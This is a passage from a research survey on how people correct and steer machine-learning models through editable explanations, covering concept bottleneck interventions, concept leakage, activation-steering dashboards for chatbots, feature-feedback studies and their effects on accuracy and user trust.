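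Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by copying them from the existing labels. Choosing the right concepts to correct also helps. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that an informed choice could cut the error more than tenfold compared with the usual procedure, for the same number of corrections.

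How well corrections work depends on how the two stages were trained. If the second stage learns from the true concept values, it works well with a person's corrections but is slightly less accurate without them. If both stages learn together, the first stage's concept values can drift from the true ones whenever that improves the final prediction. One x-ray model trained this way, with little weight on getting the concepts right, made slightly worse predictions when researchers corrected its concept values.

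### Making a correction last

Setting the spur to zero doesn't change the model, so if the next x-ray has the same flaw, the first stage will predict a spur again. An ordinary concept correction is therefore closer to an override than to an editable explanation. When the radiologist is only exploring, it works like a what-if tool.

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory that reuses corrections:

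1. When a person corrects a case, the program stores the corrected concepts together with the network's *encoding* of the image, a list of numbers from just before the concept layer.
2. For each new image, it finds the stored encoding that is nearest.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction. Otherwise the model makes its prediction as usual.

If the flawed x-ray had the encoding (2.0, 1.0) and a new one has (2.3, 1.4), the distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the program removes the spur from the new case too. It would do the same to a similar x-ray with a real spur, so the researchers look for the largest threshold at which reusing corrections doesn't lower accuracy on labelled examples.

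| Accuracy of the final prediction | No memory | With memory | Retrained on the corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted bird photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| Odd or even digits, with few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Odd or even digits, with misleading colours | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory helped in all three tests, although retraining helped more in two of them. The bird test was fairly easy because the stored corrections came from undistorted versions of the same photographs. All the corrections were simulated and correct. A person's wrong correction would also spread to similar cases, but they could find and delete it in the memory, which is much harder after retraining.

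A person can also make a lasting change by editing the second stage. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which people removed unhelpful concepts from a model after the data had changed. This worked better than removing concepts at random and almost as well as retraining.

### When a concept carries hidden information

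A correct edit can still make a prediction worse if the concept's number contains more than the concept. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. Suppose the two stages learn together, and the first comes to give a spur 0.6 in mild cases and 0.9 in severe ones. The screen reports "spur present" for both, but the second stage uses the difference:

score = −6 + 8 × bone spur

A patient has mild arthritis and a spur. The network gives the spur concept a value of 0.6, and the patient's score is −1.2, or a 23.1% probability of severe arthritis. A radiologist agrees that there is a spur and sets the concept to 1, which raises the score to 2 and the probability to 88.1%. She was right about the spur, but the 0.6 also indicated that the case was mild, and her edit erased that information.

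*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* demonstrates leakage with a 2022 experiment that deliberately used concepts irrelevant to the answer. A model that passed on concept scores between 0 and 1 was still highly accurate. When the researchers rounded the scores to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, as expected with irrelevant concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds what the true concepts allow. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 85%, the leakage is five percentage points.

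Information can also leak between concepts, so that the number for wing colour encodes something about the beak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats rounding, combined with training the two stages separately, as enough to eliminate leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) suggests that leakage may remain even with rounded values.

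Rounding can lower accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. For *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. One with almost no leakage was 47.6% accurate, while another, which had 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts, reached 73.3%. Models with so many unnamed numbers often stop responding to corrections, so the researcher also trained this one to predict well when all 22 concepts had their true values. Corrections then improved its accuracy, and for each species it relied most on nearly the same concepts as the first model.

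Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than a partial explanation of an inaccurate one. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to identify the right species, but someone trying to repair the classifier can't interpret or correct the 500 unnamed numbers.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

Few people will check every concept in a long list, and a partial correction can do harm even without leakage. For example, a patient with severe arthritis might have a narrowed joint but no spur. If the first stage gets both concepts wrong, the errors cancel out in the first formula, so correcting only one of them makes the prediction worse.

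| Concepts corrected | Narrowed joint | Bone spur | Probability of severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.8 | 73.1% |
| Spur only | 0.4 | 0 | 19.8% |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 73.1% |

A radiologist who notices the false spur but not the missed narrowing turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether correcting only some concepts can increase the loss of bird classifiers that use 50 named concepts and some unnamed numbers. They trained the classifiers as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 orders. Correcting all 50 reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than it had been with no corrections.

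Their remedy is to add a penalty during training whenever one more correction makes things worse:

penalty = max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

The penalty lowered the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. It also reduced the average worst increase in loss by 93%. The original share is less alarming than it sounds, because any increase in loss counted, however small. But these losses are averages over many photographs, which can hide large changes in individual cases like the one in the table.

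### Do people make the corrections?

In the experiments described so far, a program supplied the corrections. Furby and colleagues instead gave concept sliders to people. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology had sliders while diagnosing skin conditions from ten images each, and only seven of them moved one. In a blackjack game where a model gave advice, 52 of the 104 players had sliders, and only 23 of those 52 moved one.

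The experts made 93 changes, of which 14 altered the model's diagnosis. About half looked like corrections, and the rest like attempts to see how the model would respond. A larger share of the blackjack players' changes looked exploratory (160 of 243). People came to agree with the model more often, but their decisions did not become significantly more accurate.

In a larger project, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested when concepts help. They asked 363 people to spot fraudulent e-mails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each model used six concepts and correctly classified eight of the ten items each person saw. For the e-mails, people were 76% accurate without help, 81% when they saw only the model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The group that could edit the concepts did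 no better, at 83%.

The read-only concepts were most useful for e-mails the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of those e-mails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. People who could edit the concepts did so mainly where the model had misjudged one, as the designers intended.

Across both tasks, Bogani and colleagues conclude that editing can improve accuracy if the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify, and people use the controls. For example, a striped chest is easier to identify than an "operational tone" in an e-mail. The link between using the controls and accuracy is weaker evidence that editing helps, because people who chose to use them may have been more careful to begin with.

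### A dashboard for a chatbot

Language models don't have a layer of named concepts, but researchers can search for concepts in their *activations*, the numbers that each layer calculates as the model processes text. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024). Their interface, TalkTuner, shows what the chatbot's activations indicate about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change the activations to indicate something else.

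The method relies on *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The researchers had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with different kinds of user. To read a user's age, the program adds "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and collects the 5,120 activations at the end. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability.

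To change what the chatbot does, the program pushes its activations in a chosen direction while it writes:

new activations = old activations + N × direction

The researchers set the strength, N, to 8 and applied the change in ten of the chatbot's layers. They took the direction from a second set of probes, trained on activations at the end of the user's message. These "control" probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at identifying a user's attributes but better at changing the answers. In tests with 30 questions per attribute, another language model could match the answers to the intended kind of user 93% to 100% of the time with the control probes, compared with 80% to 93% with the reading probes. Clicking beside the bar for gender therefore changes the activations using a different probe from the one that sets the bar.

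A pinned attribute, unlike a correction to one x-ray, affects every answer until the user unpins it, and it can affect more than she expects. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before. When a user made the same change while planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives, the chatbot planned an eight-day trip.

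Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, its dashboard correctly identified their age, gender and education 78% of the time. Its average accuracy over all turns was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The dashboard could be useful even when what it showed about the user was wrong. One man found that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard correctly showed that it was treating him as a woman, which he could then correct. Three people noticed that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. The study was too small to measure how common such differences are, but these users could not easily have found them just by reading the answers they received.

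### Sliders on features that nobody chose

TalkTuner's designers chose four attributes to look for in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* finds features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and then back into activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses autoencoders with about 131,000 features. A language model usually gives each feature a label, such as "baseball", and an interface can then put a slider beside each label.

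Moving the slider fixes the feature at a new value. If the feature's current value is z and the person sets it to α, the program calculates

new activations = old activations + (α − z) × direction of the feature

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the person moves the slider from 0 to 5. The program adds 3 to the first activation and 4 to the second. If another feature's direction is (0.8, 0.6), this also moves the activations 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6, or 4.8, along that direction. Moving one slider therefore affects the rest of the network much as if both features had been changed. In real layers, which have thousands of activations, most directions still overlap, but far less than in this example.

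In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of steering with simpler methods. They took 500 concepts from lists of autoencoder labels for each of four layers in two Gemma language models, and tried to make the models mention each concept while following an unrelated instruction. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

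| Method | How it introduces the concept | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks for it in words | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the network | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the labelled feature's direction | 0.165 |

Turning up the strength didn't solve the problem, because stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction.

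### Does the label predict what the slider does?

A label usually describes the text in which a feature is active. A person moving the slider needs to know what the model will write when the feature is turned up, which may not match the label. Wu and colleagues replaced each labelled feature with the one that best detected the concept in example texts. The AUC for detecting the concept rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They also blame the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss broader ideas.

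Better labels do improve steering. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features with the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA, though still below prompting. Most of the improvement remained without a filter that selected features for their effect on the output. The labels therefore predicted those effects fairly well, even though they were based on what the features detected.

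The two results may differ because AxBench needed a feature for every concept on its list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the clearest matches. An interface could do the same and offer a few dozen tested sliders instead of 131,000 untested ones. Without such tests, people can't rely on a slider's label to predict what the slider will do.

*LatentGandr* (2026) reports that participants who used sliders to control image generation found it somewhat unclear which visual features each slider controlled, especially when one slider changed several features at once or two sliders had overlapping effects.

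Asking for a poem about baseball is easier and works better than using a slider to get one. Sliders are more useful when people don't know what to ask for. TalkTuner, for example, let users see what the chatbot assumed about them before they decided whether to change it. Newer prototypes also use sliders for matters of taste. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) has one for preferences such as how much to spend, and *DimSteer* (2026) generates writing-style sliders for each prompt.

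## When do edits make a classifier worse?

An edit can raise the score a person sees on screen but leave the classifier no better, or worse, on new cases. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested this with 25 people who had studied or used machine learning. They asked each person which words a classifier should use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

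### Choosing words for a film-review classifier

For each person, the researchers drew 400 reviews to train the classifier and another 100, called a development set, to score it during editing. They held out 2,500 more. The classifier was a random forest that started with about 6,460 words and short phrases.

Each person judged 56 of the most informative words, one at a time. For each word, the screen showed ten review snippets containing it and the classifier's F1 score on the development set with and without it. If the person called the word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier before showing the next word.

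| Average F1 score | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Development set (score visible) | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Held-out reviews (score hidden) | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The fall on held-out reviews was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This is a little surprising, because with the spread of results that Wu and colleagues report, an average fall of 0.011 among 25 people would normally be significant. At the least, about 17 minutes of work brought no improvement, although participants saw a gain of 0.04 on screen. Some people ended up with better classifiers, but the researchers found nothing that set them apart, such as the number of words they removed. Even these people's scores went up and down along the way.

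A score based on 100 reviews is easy to improve by accident. Suppose someone tries 20 useless edits, and each happens to correct or spoil the prediction for one of those reviews. If ten correct a prediction and she keeps only those, the screen will show ten more correct predictions, but she has no reason to expect any improvement on other reviews.

The participants relied mainly on their own sense of which words mattered, but this didn't improve the classifiers either. On average, they removed 28.3 of the 56 words, including 14.2 that the score favoured removing. The score favoured removing 25.8 words overall, so someone who removed 28.3 at random would have agreed with it about 13 times. A statistical model of the participants' choices gave a word's emotional strength about three times as much weight as the score. The researchers found much the same in a separate test, in which 100 online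 workers judged words with made-up scores.

### Simulating 97,200 editing sessions

To test whether the result depended on this set-up, Wu and colleagues simulated 97,200 editing sessions. Some simulated users accepted changes that favoured emotional words, some accepted changes that raised the development score, and some balanced the two, as the 25 participants had. Their editing strategies included deleting words, replacing a word such as "destroy" with longer phrases such as "destroy the movie", and repairing one misclassified document at a time.

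The researchers repeated this with film reviews, tweets and spam, using three types of classifier and different amounts of data. Each session ran until the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so the users didn't fail just because they stopped too early.

The effect of edits on the average held-out score depended on the amount of data. With 500 examples, divided between training and development, edits helped on average. With 1,000 they had no clear effect, and with 5,000 they made the classifiers worse. Neither the basis for accepting changes nor the editing strategy made a reliable difference. This makes sense because people can often distinguish useful words from coincidences when there are too few examples to train a classifier to do so. With thousands of examples, the classifier is usually based on better evidence than the person's edits.

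Even when edits helped, the classifier could still be poor. In a pilot with only five examples, edits improved classifiers that still did little better than guessing. Across the main simulations, the amount of data affected the final score much more than the edits did, so Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling more examples may be a better use of people's time. The hockey experiment also supports this, because labels alone produced the better classifiers once the classifiers could use every word.

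Wu and colleagues stress that they tested only the choice of words for classifying text, and they don't conclude that interactive machine learning fails in general. Their participants had no personal stake in the classifier, couldn't add words, and saw no explanation of how it worked apart from the scores. The simulated users took each word's emotional strength from a dictionary that ignores context and lists "Oscar" as neutral, although it is usually praise in a film review.

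Overlapping features may also have weakened the edits. The classifier's list included phrases as well as single words, so a person could remove "worst" and leave "worst film" in place.

### Studies in which feedback about words helped

Feedback about words did help in two earlier studies, in which the classifiers had far fewer labelled examples. For *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked eight people which words were relevant to five classification problems, including baseball versus hockey. They then simulated training sessions in which a program prompted for labels and also showed words from the documents. When it showed a word that a person had marked as relevant, it gave that word more weight.

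With seven labelled messages about baseball and hockey, the word judgements raised the average F1 score from 0.49 to 0.60. With 22 messages, they raised it from 0.63 to 0.70. People took an average of 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document. Across the five problems, people recognised 65% of the 20 most informative words, while a classifier trained on 50 documents found 38%.

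The conditions were favourable because the researchers had used all the correct labels to find those 20 words and then mixed them with less useful ones, so people only had to recognise them. Wu and colleagues also object that the study had no separate development and test sets, which makes it hard to judge how well the gains would generalise.

Raghavan and colleagues also measured how many words a classifier needs when a program with access to all the labels picks them. For baseball and hockey, 25 words worked best with seven labelled messages, and 200 words worked best with 22 messages. With 1,000 labelled documents, classifiers generally did better with the whole vocabulary. A short word list that a person can easily edit is therefore most suitable when few documents are labelled, and keeping it short as more are labelled can make the classifier less accurate.

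The other study, *End-User Feature Labeling* (Das, Moore and colleagues, 2013), tested 43 people who had no background in computer science. They received 24 labelled newsgroup messages about computers, medicine, space and things for sale, and had 12 minutes to highlight any text that seemed typical of a topic. Each person marked 32 features on average, and about 40% of these were new to the classifier, such as the phrase "space shuttle" or the words "for sale" together with a dollar sign.

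Every method that learned only from the labelled messages improved when it used all the features a person chose. The best was the one Settles used in DUALIST. But the features people chose sometimes scored about ten percentage points lower than an ideal set chosen using all the correct labels. The most informative word for medicine was "writes", which nobody chose.

Some failures also don't show up in the averages. In an earlier report on the same 43 people, Wong, Oberst and colleagues (2011) graphed each person's results. Some people's choices made the classifier worse, more often with one learning method than with another.

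### Why did the results differ?

| Study | Labelled training examples | What people did | Live score? | Effect on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavan and colleagues | 7 or 22 | Marked relevant words | No | Better |
| Das and colleagues | 24 | Marked words and added new features | No | Better with most methods |
| Wu and colleagues | 400 | Removed words | Yes | No improvement |

The amount of training data is the best-supported explanation. When Wu and colleagues varied it but kept the editing strategies the same, the edits went from helpful to harmful.

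Adding features seems to have mattered less, at least for newsgroup messages. When Das and colleagues used only people's choices among existing words, two of the methods still improved clearly. Including the features people added raised the scores only slightly. Added features would probably matter more to someone like Alice, whose important words may not have appeared in any message yet.

The evidence about live scores is less direct, because nobody compared the same people with and without them. The score in the 2019 experiment gave a false impression of progress. But the simulated users who judged words only by emotional strength did no better than those who followed the score, so hiding the score alone probably wouldn't have made the edits useful.

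The choice of test data can also matter. *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues, 2021) used film reviews in which people had highlighted the evidence for each label. On new film reviews, a neural network called ELECTRA was about 92% to 93% accurate with or without the highlights. On Yelp reviews, the highlights raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 84.6% with one training method and to 94.7% with another.

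Highlights didn't help when the task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Katakkar and colleagues suggest this is because a word such as "amazing" signals praise in almost any review, while few words signal a contradiction wherever they appear. People highlighted about 21% of the different words in the film reviews at least once, compared with 80% in the sentence task.

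Feedback can therefore help a classifier handle a new kind of data even if it makes no difference on the original kind. Wu and colleagues could not have detected this benefit, because they trained and tested on reviews from the same source. With CoExplain, people's edits helped the classifier on the new kind of data but made it less accurate on the original data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

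People may also repeat what the interface has just shown them. Suppose a program that predicts product ratings has learned from its training reviews that the word "sturdy" has an 80% probability of being relevant. It displays this figure, and a person with no strong opinion agrees. If the program treats her answer as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 94.1%, as happened when naive Bayes counted "stanley" and "cup" separately, even though she has added no information. If the original 80% was due to chance, the program now counts a coincidence in the training reviews as something a person knew.

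In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) call this double use of data. Their correction assumes that a person's answer already combines what she knew with what she saw, so the program divides out what she saw:

evidence from the person = odds she gives / odds she was shown

If she agrees with the 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the result is 4/4 = 1 and nothing changes. If she raises it to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the result is 9/4 = 2.25. The program multiplies its own odds of 4 by 2.25 and gets 9 to 1, or 90%. Without the correction, it would have multiplied 4 by 9 and reached 97.3%. For a single word, the corrected program therefore uses her answer as the final probability.

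The researchers tested this with 48 students and university researchers, and analysed the results of 45. The classifier was trained on 500 reviews and predicted star ratings for kitchen products. People used sliders to rate how relevant 70 words and phrases were. For 23 people the sliders started at zero, and for the other 22 they started at the classifier's own estimates.

| Feedback | Average squared error on 4,649 test reviews |
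|---|---|
| None | 1.835 |
| Sliders started at zero | 1.749 |
| Sliders started at the program's estimates | 1.744 |
| Same answers, with the correction | 1.705 |

People's feedback helped in every version, and the correction increased the gain by about 40%. The displayed estimates also seem to have influenced people's answers. The program gave "recommend" a 16% chance of being relevant. People whose sliders started at zero rated it at 84% on average, but those who saw the estimate rated it at 74%.

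The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people who saw the estimates, including ten who said they hadn't paid much attention to them, so double use of data may not be the only reason it helped. The correction also weakens most feedback, and Daee and colleagues didn't test whether giving all the answers less weight would have worked as well. They acknowledge that people don't combine evidence as neatly as the formula assumes.

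### Biased and malicious edits

People can also damage correct explanations. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box marking where a classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The researchers mainly tested whether seeing many errors early would bias later corrections, and found only small effects.

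However, in the first of their two experiments, when the box was exactly right on a difficult image, the box people submitted overlapped it by only 67% on average. People were therefore moving some boxes they should have left alone. The classifier was fictitious, so the study can't show how much these mistakes would have harmed a real one. People given more than six seconds might also have made fewer mistakes.

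Some correct patterns also look like errors. In *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, Qu, Arguello and Wang give the example of "problems", which predicts a favourable product review. This may be because satisfied customers often write "no problems". Removing the word because it seems negative would delete a useful clue. The link between asthma and a lower risk of death looked just as strange, but the doctors knew how it had arisen and had good reason to remove it.

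A prejudiced edit can be hard to detect. Suppose an employee of a lender distrusts people from one small district and edits the classifier to lower their scores. Overall accuracy would hardly change, as with the edit for pneumonia patients over 100. If the records consist of decisions by equally prejudiced staff, accuracy could rise.

Someone who wanted to sabotage the model could use the same controls. In a personal mail program, the damage would mostly affect the person who made the edit, but in a model shared by staff at a hospital or bank, one person's edit affects everyone's cases. None of the participants in these experiments was trying to do harm, so the results provide little evidence of how well an interface would withstand sabotage.

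*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an algorithm, published by Dasgupta and Sabato in 2020, that learns from a teacher who sometimes breaks the rules for giving feedback. Its guaranteed maximum number of mistakes depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules. This guarantee is reassuring if bad feedback is rare, but much less so if someone keeps supplying it on purpose.

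### How well do the safeguards work?

Held-out data revealed the false progress in the 2019 experiment. A similar gap appears in *PersonaEdit* (2026), which tests ways of editing a model to suit one person's preferences. Performance rose by 49.58 points on the examples used for editing, but by only 1.60 points on other examples about the same topic.

Held-out data stop being a fair test once people adjust their edits in response to the results. Daee and colleagues point out that the data then become another training set. Wu and colleagues suggest a "reusable holdout", a method that limits how much repeated tests reveal about individual examples, but they didn't try it with users.

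Measuring a small change in accuracy also takes many examples. If a classifier is 77% accurate, the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.8 with 2,500. People with few labelled examples have the most to gain from editing, but they are also the least able to spare examples for testing. An organisation with plenty of data should also check each affected group separately.

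Another safeguard is to limit how strongly an edit acts. Raghavan and colleagues multiplied the values of relevant words by ten but kept the other words in the model, because they expected people to overlook some useful ones. In the 2019 experiment, calling a word irrelevant removed it entirely.

Das and colleagues provide better evidence that the way a program uses feedback matters. They fed the same people's choices into two related methods. The first used the choices to adjust how the classifier learned from labelled messages, and the classifier improved. The second also used them to guess labels for thousands of unlabelled messages, and the classifier ended up worse than one with no feedback. Limiting the reach of an edit may therefore matter as much as limiting its strength. But a program that weakens edits too much will frustrate people, as the 2008 prototype did when it seemed to "disobey"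 its users.

Organisations could also have a second person review each edit. None of these experiments tested this, but a reviewer could use GAM Changer's history of edits and the reasons for them. A reviewer should catch slips and obvious sabotage, but may well share the editor's misconceptions. All 43 people in the newsgroup study overlooked "writes", and the 25 participants in the 2019 study weighed words similarly. A reviewer with different expertise would probably be more useful, especially if they checked the cases an edit changed as well as the stated reason for it.

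*Talking Back* (2025) describes interactive systems that challenge an expert's input with counterexamples, and one called FRANK that takes a "skeptical learning" approach. If someone tried to remove the word "problems" from a product-review classifier, such a program could first show them the favourable reviews that the classifier would get wrong after the edit.

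## How does being able to edit change people's trust and expectations?

People may trust a classifier more when they can correct it, even if it hasn't yet used any of their corrections. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found this in the first of two online experiments, each with 180 people (*No Explainability without Accountability*, 2020).

Participants imagined sorting their boss's e-mail and deciding whether to use a classifier that separated hockey messages from baseball ones. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on 16 messages, and it was 76.5% accurate. In the second, they trained it on 200, and it was 94.4% accurate. Everyone saw predictions for the same 20 messages, of which the weaker classifier got five wrong and the stronger one got two wrong.

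Half the participants saw an explanation, which highlighted the three most influential words in each message. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third gave feature feedback by naming three useful words and the sport they indicated. Afterwards, participants rated statements about using the classifier for their boss's mail. The table shows the share who agreed at least slightly that they would feel frustrated, and the share who agreed at least slightly that they would trust it.

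| What people had | Frustrated, weaker classifier | Trusted it, weaker classifier | Frustrated, stronger classifier | Trusted it, stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no feedback | 50% | 57% | 7% | 90% |
| Label feedback only | 27% | 73% | 20% | 70% |
| Feature feedback only | 23% | 77% | 20% | 63% |
| Explanation only | 73% | 30% | 23% | 73% |
| Explanation and label feedback | 62% | 38% | 27% | 77% |
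| Explanation and feature feedback | 48% | 45% | 10% | 83% |

With the weaker classifier, explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, while both kinds of feedback did the opposite. The researchers had expected explanations to frustrate people mainly by showing them faults they couldn't fix. If so, feedback should have helped most when people saw an explanation, but it helped about as much without one. Participants' comments suggest the classifier's poor reasoning itself annoyed them. The explanations may also have made the classifier look worse than necessary, because they sometimes highlighted words that favoured the other sport.

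Of the six conditions, an explanation with feature feedback is the closest to an editable explanation. With the weaker classifier, people in this condition were about as frustrated as those who had neither an explanation nor feedback, and they trusted the classifier somewhat less. Their lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the classifier was wrong about a quarter of the time. It is more worrying that 77% of the people who gave feedback by naming words, without seeing which words the classifier used, trusted it.

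With the stronger classifier, frustration didn't differ significantly between the groups. Trust was lowest among people who had to name words without seeing an explanation, and significantly lower than among people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people don't want to give detailed feedback without understanding why the classifier needs it.

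### Expecting the classifier to improve

The classifier didn't change during either experiment. The researchers told participants that it would learn from their feedback after the twentieth message, but applied the feedback only after the study. Participants answered the questions without seeing any new predictions. The experiments therefore measure the effect of offering control, and can't show whether people would still trust the classifier after seeing what their corrections did.

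The promise of an update also makes the trust ratings harder to interpret, because some people may have been rating the improved classifier they expected to get. Both classifiers did improve when the researchers later applied the feedback. The weaker classifier's average accuracy rose to 83.6% with label corrections and 86.2% with feature feedback. The stronger classifier improved less, to 95.1% and 95.8% respectively.

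But many people expected improvement without having given any feedback. With the weaker classifier, 76% of those who gave feature feedback thought it would do better on new messages, as did 59% of those who gave label feedback and 47% of those who gave none. The researchers also showed everyone a message that the classifier had misclassified earlier. Of the 60 people who had given no feedback, 53% thought it would now classify the message correctly. Asked why, 28% of them said that it would learn from its mistakes, and only 13% pointed out that it had nothing to learn from.

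Explanations made no significant difference to these expectations. A designer who offers a read-only explanation should still tell people that the model isn't learning from them, since about half may assume that it is. Feature feedback raises expectations further, so an interface that accepts it needs to either improve the model somewhat or tell people how little improvement to expect.

### Steering a diabetes model

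In *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), people's changes did take effect. Seventy healthcare workers and trainees tried to improve a model that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women. They edited the training data rather than the explanation itself. They could remove a feature such as diastolic blood pressure, exclude patients above a chosen age, or ask the program to correct problems such as extreme values. The model then retrained, and the explanations changed to match.

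The researchers compared three dashboards. One described the training data, including the spread of each feature and a score for data quality. Another showed the model's main decision rules and the importance of each risk factor. The third combined the two. Each participant had 15 minutes to raise the displayed accuracy, which started at 80%.

Of the 18 people with the combined dashboard, 16 raised the model's accuracy, compared with about half of the other 52. Their final accuracy was also significantly higher, although they found the task more demanding. When they changed the data by hand, 75% of their attempts beat the starting accuracy, versus 64% for people who saw only the data explanations and 46% for those who saw only the model explanations. Automatic corrections succeeded less often than manual changes in all three groups.

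The more successful group didn't trust the model significantly more, and neither their tested nor their self-rated understanding of it was significantly better. Bhattacharya and colleagues infer that the extra effort didn't harm trust or understanding. But with only 18 to 27 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also can't show how editing affects trust, because all three groups could edit.

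The accuracy gains are less certain than they look. The researchers told the 70 participants to finish with the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the screen. In the film-review experiment by Wu, Weld and Heer, a similar gain disappeared on held-out reviews. Most of the 70 participants were also under 30, and 13 had less than a year's experience in healthcare.

Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers suggest why people might trust a model they have edited. Twelve said that changing the data improved their understanding or trust. One, who had removed extreme values herself, explained, "I trust the system better now as there are no extreme values". Her reason doesn't depend on whether the predictions improved, though cleaner data may well produce a better model. Another participant saw the accuracy rise but couldn't tell why. Six of the ten interviewees who saw only the model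 explanations were wary of changing the data by hand, in case a mistake led to poor predictions.

### Settings that do nothing

A control can please people even when it doesn't work. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) studied settings for a social media feed, some that worked and some that behaved randomly. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had a setting, whether or not the setting worked. People often blamed themselves when the results weren't what they expected.

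One setting was a slider for the popularity of posts on Twitter. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fake version raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but its own, larger experiment found a much weaker effect.

In one study, 762 people browsed a feed of Twitter posts for 60 seconds. Some had no setting, some had a slider that filtered posts by their number of likes, some had a fake slider that divided the posts into random groups, and others had a button that only swapped the first two threads. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. A follow-up focused on regular Twitter users also found little difference.

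Part of the original effect may have had a cause other than placebo. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so even a random slider let people see more posts. In the 2025 experiment, people could scroll to see more.

Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Those who did felt slightly more in control and slightly more satisfied, and the effect was about as large with the fake slider as with the working one. Having a slider without using it didn't make people more satisfied. The swap button didn't either, so clicking on something wasn't enough to raise satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who expected the slider to improve their feed then saw the feed more favourably.

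*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually did make that outcome more likely. However, people who used the fake slider did feel more in control.

### How can a person tell that an edit worked?

Feeling satisfied or in control is poor evidence that an edit worked, because a fake setting can produce both feelings. People who used LIMEADE's topic ratings felt more in control of their recommendations but didn't rate the recommendations any higher. People need to know whether an edit changed the predictions as they intended, and whether the new predictions are better.

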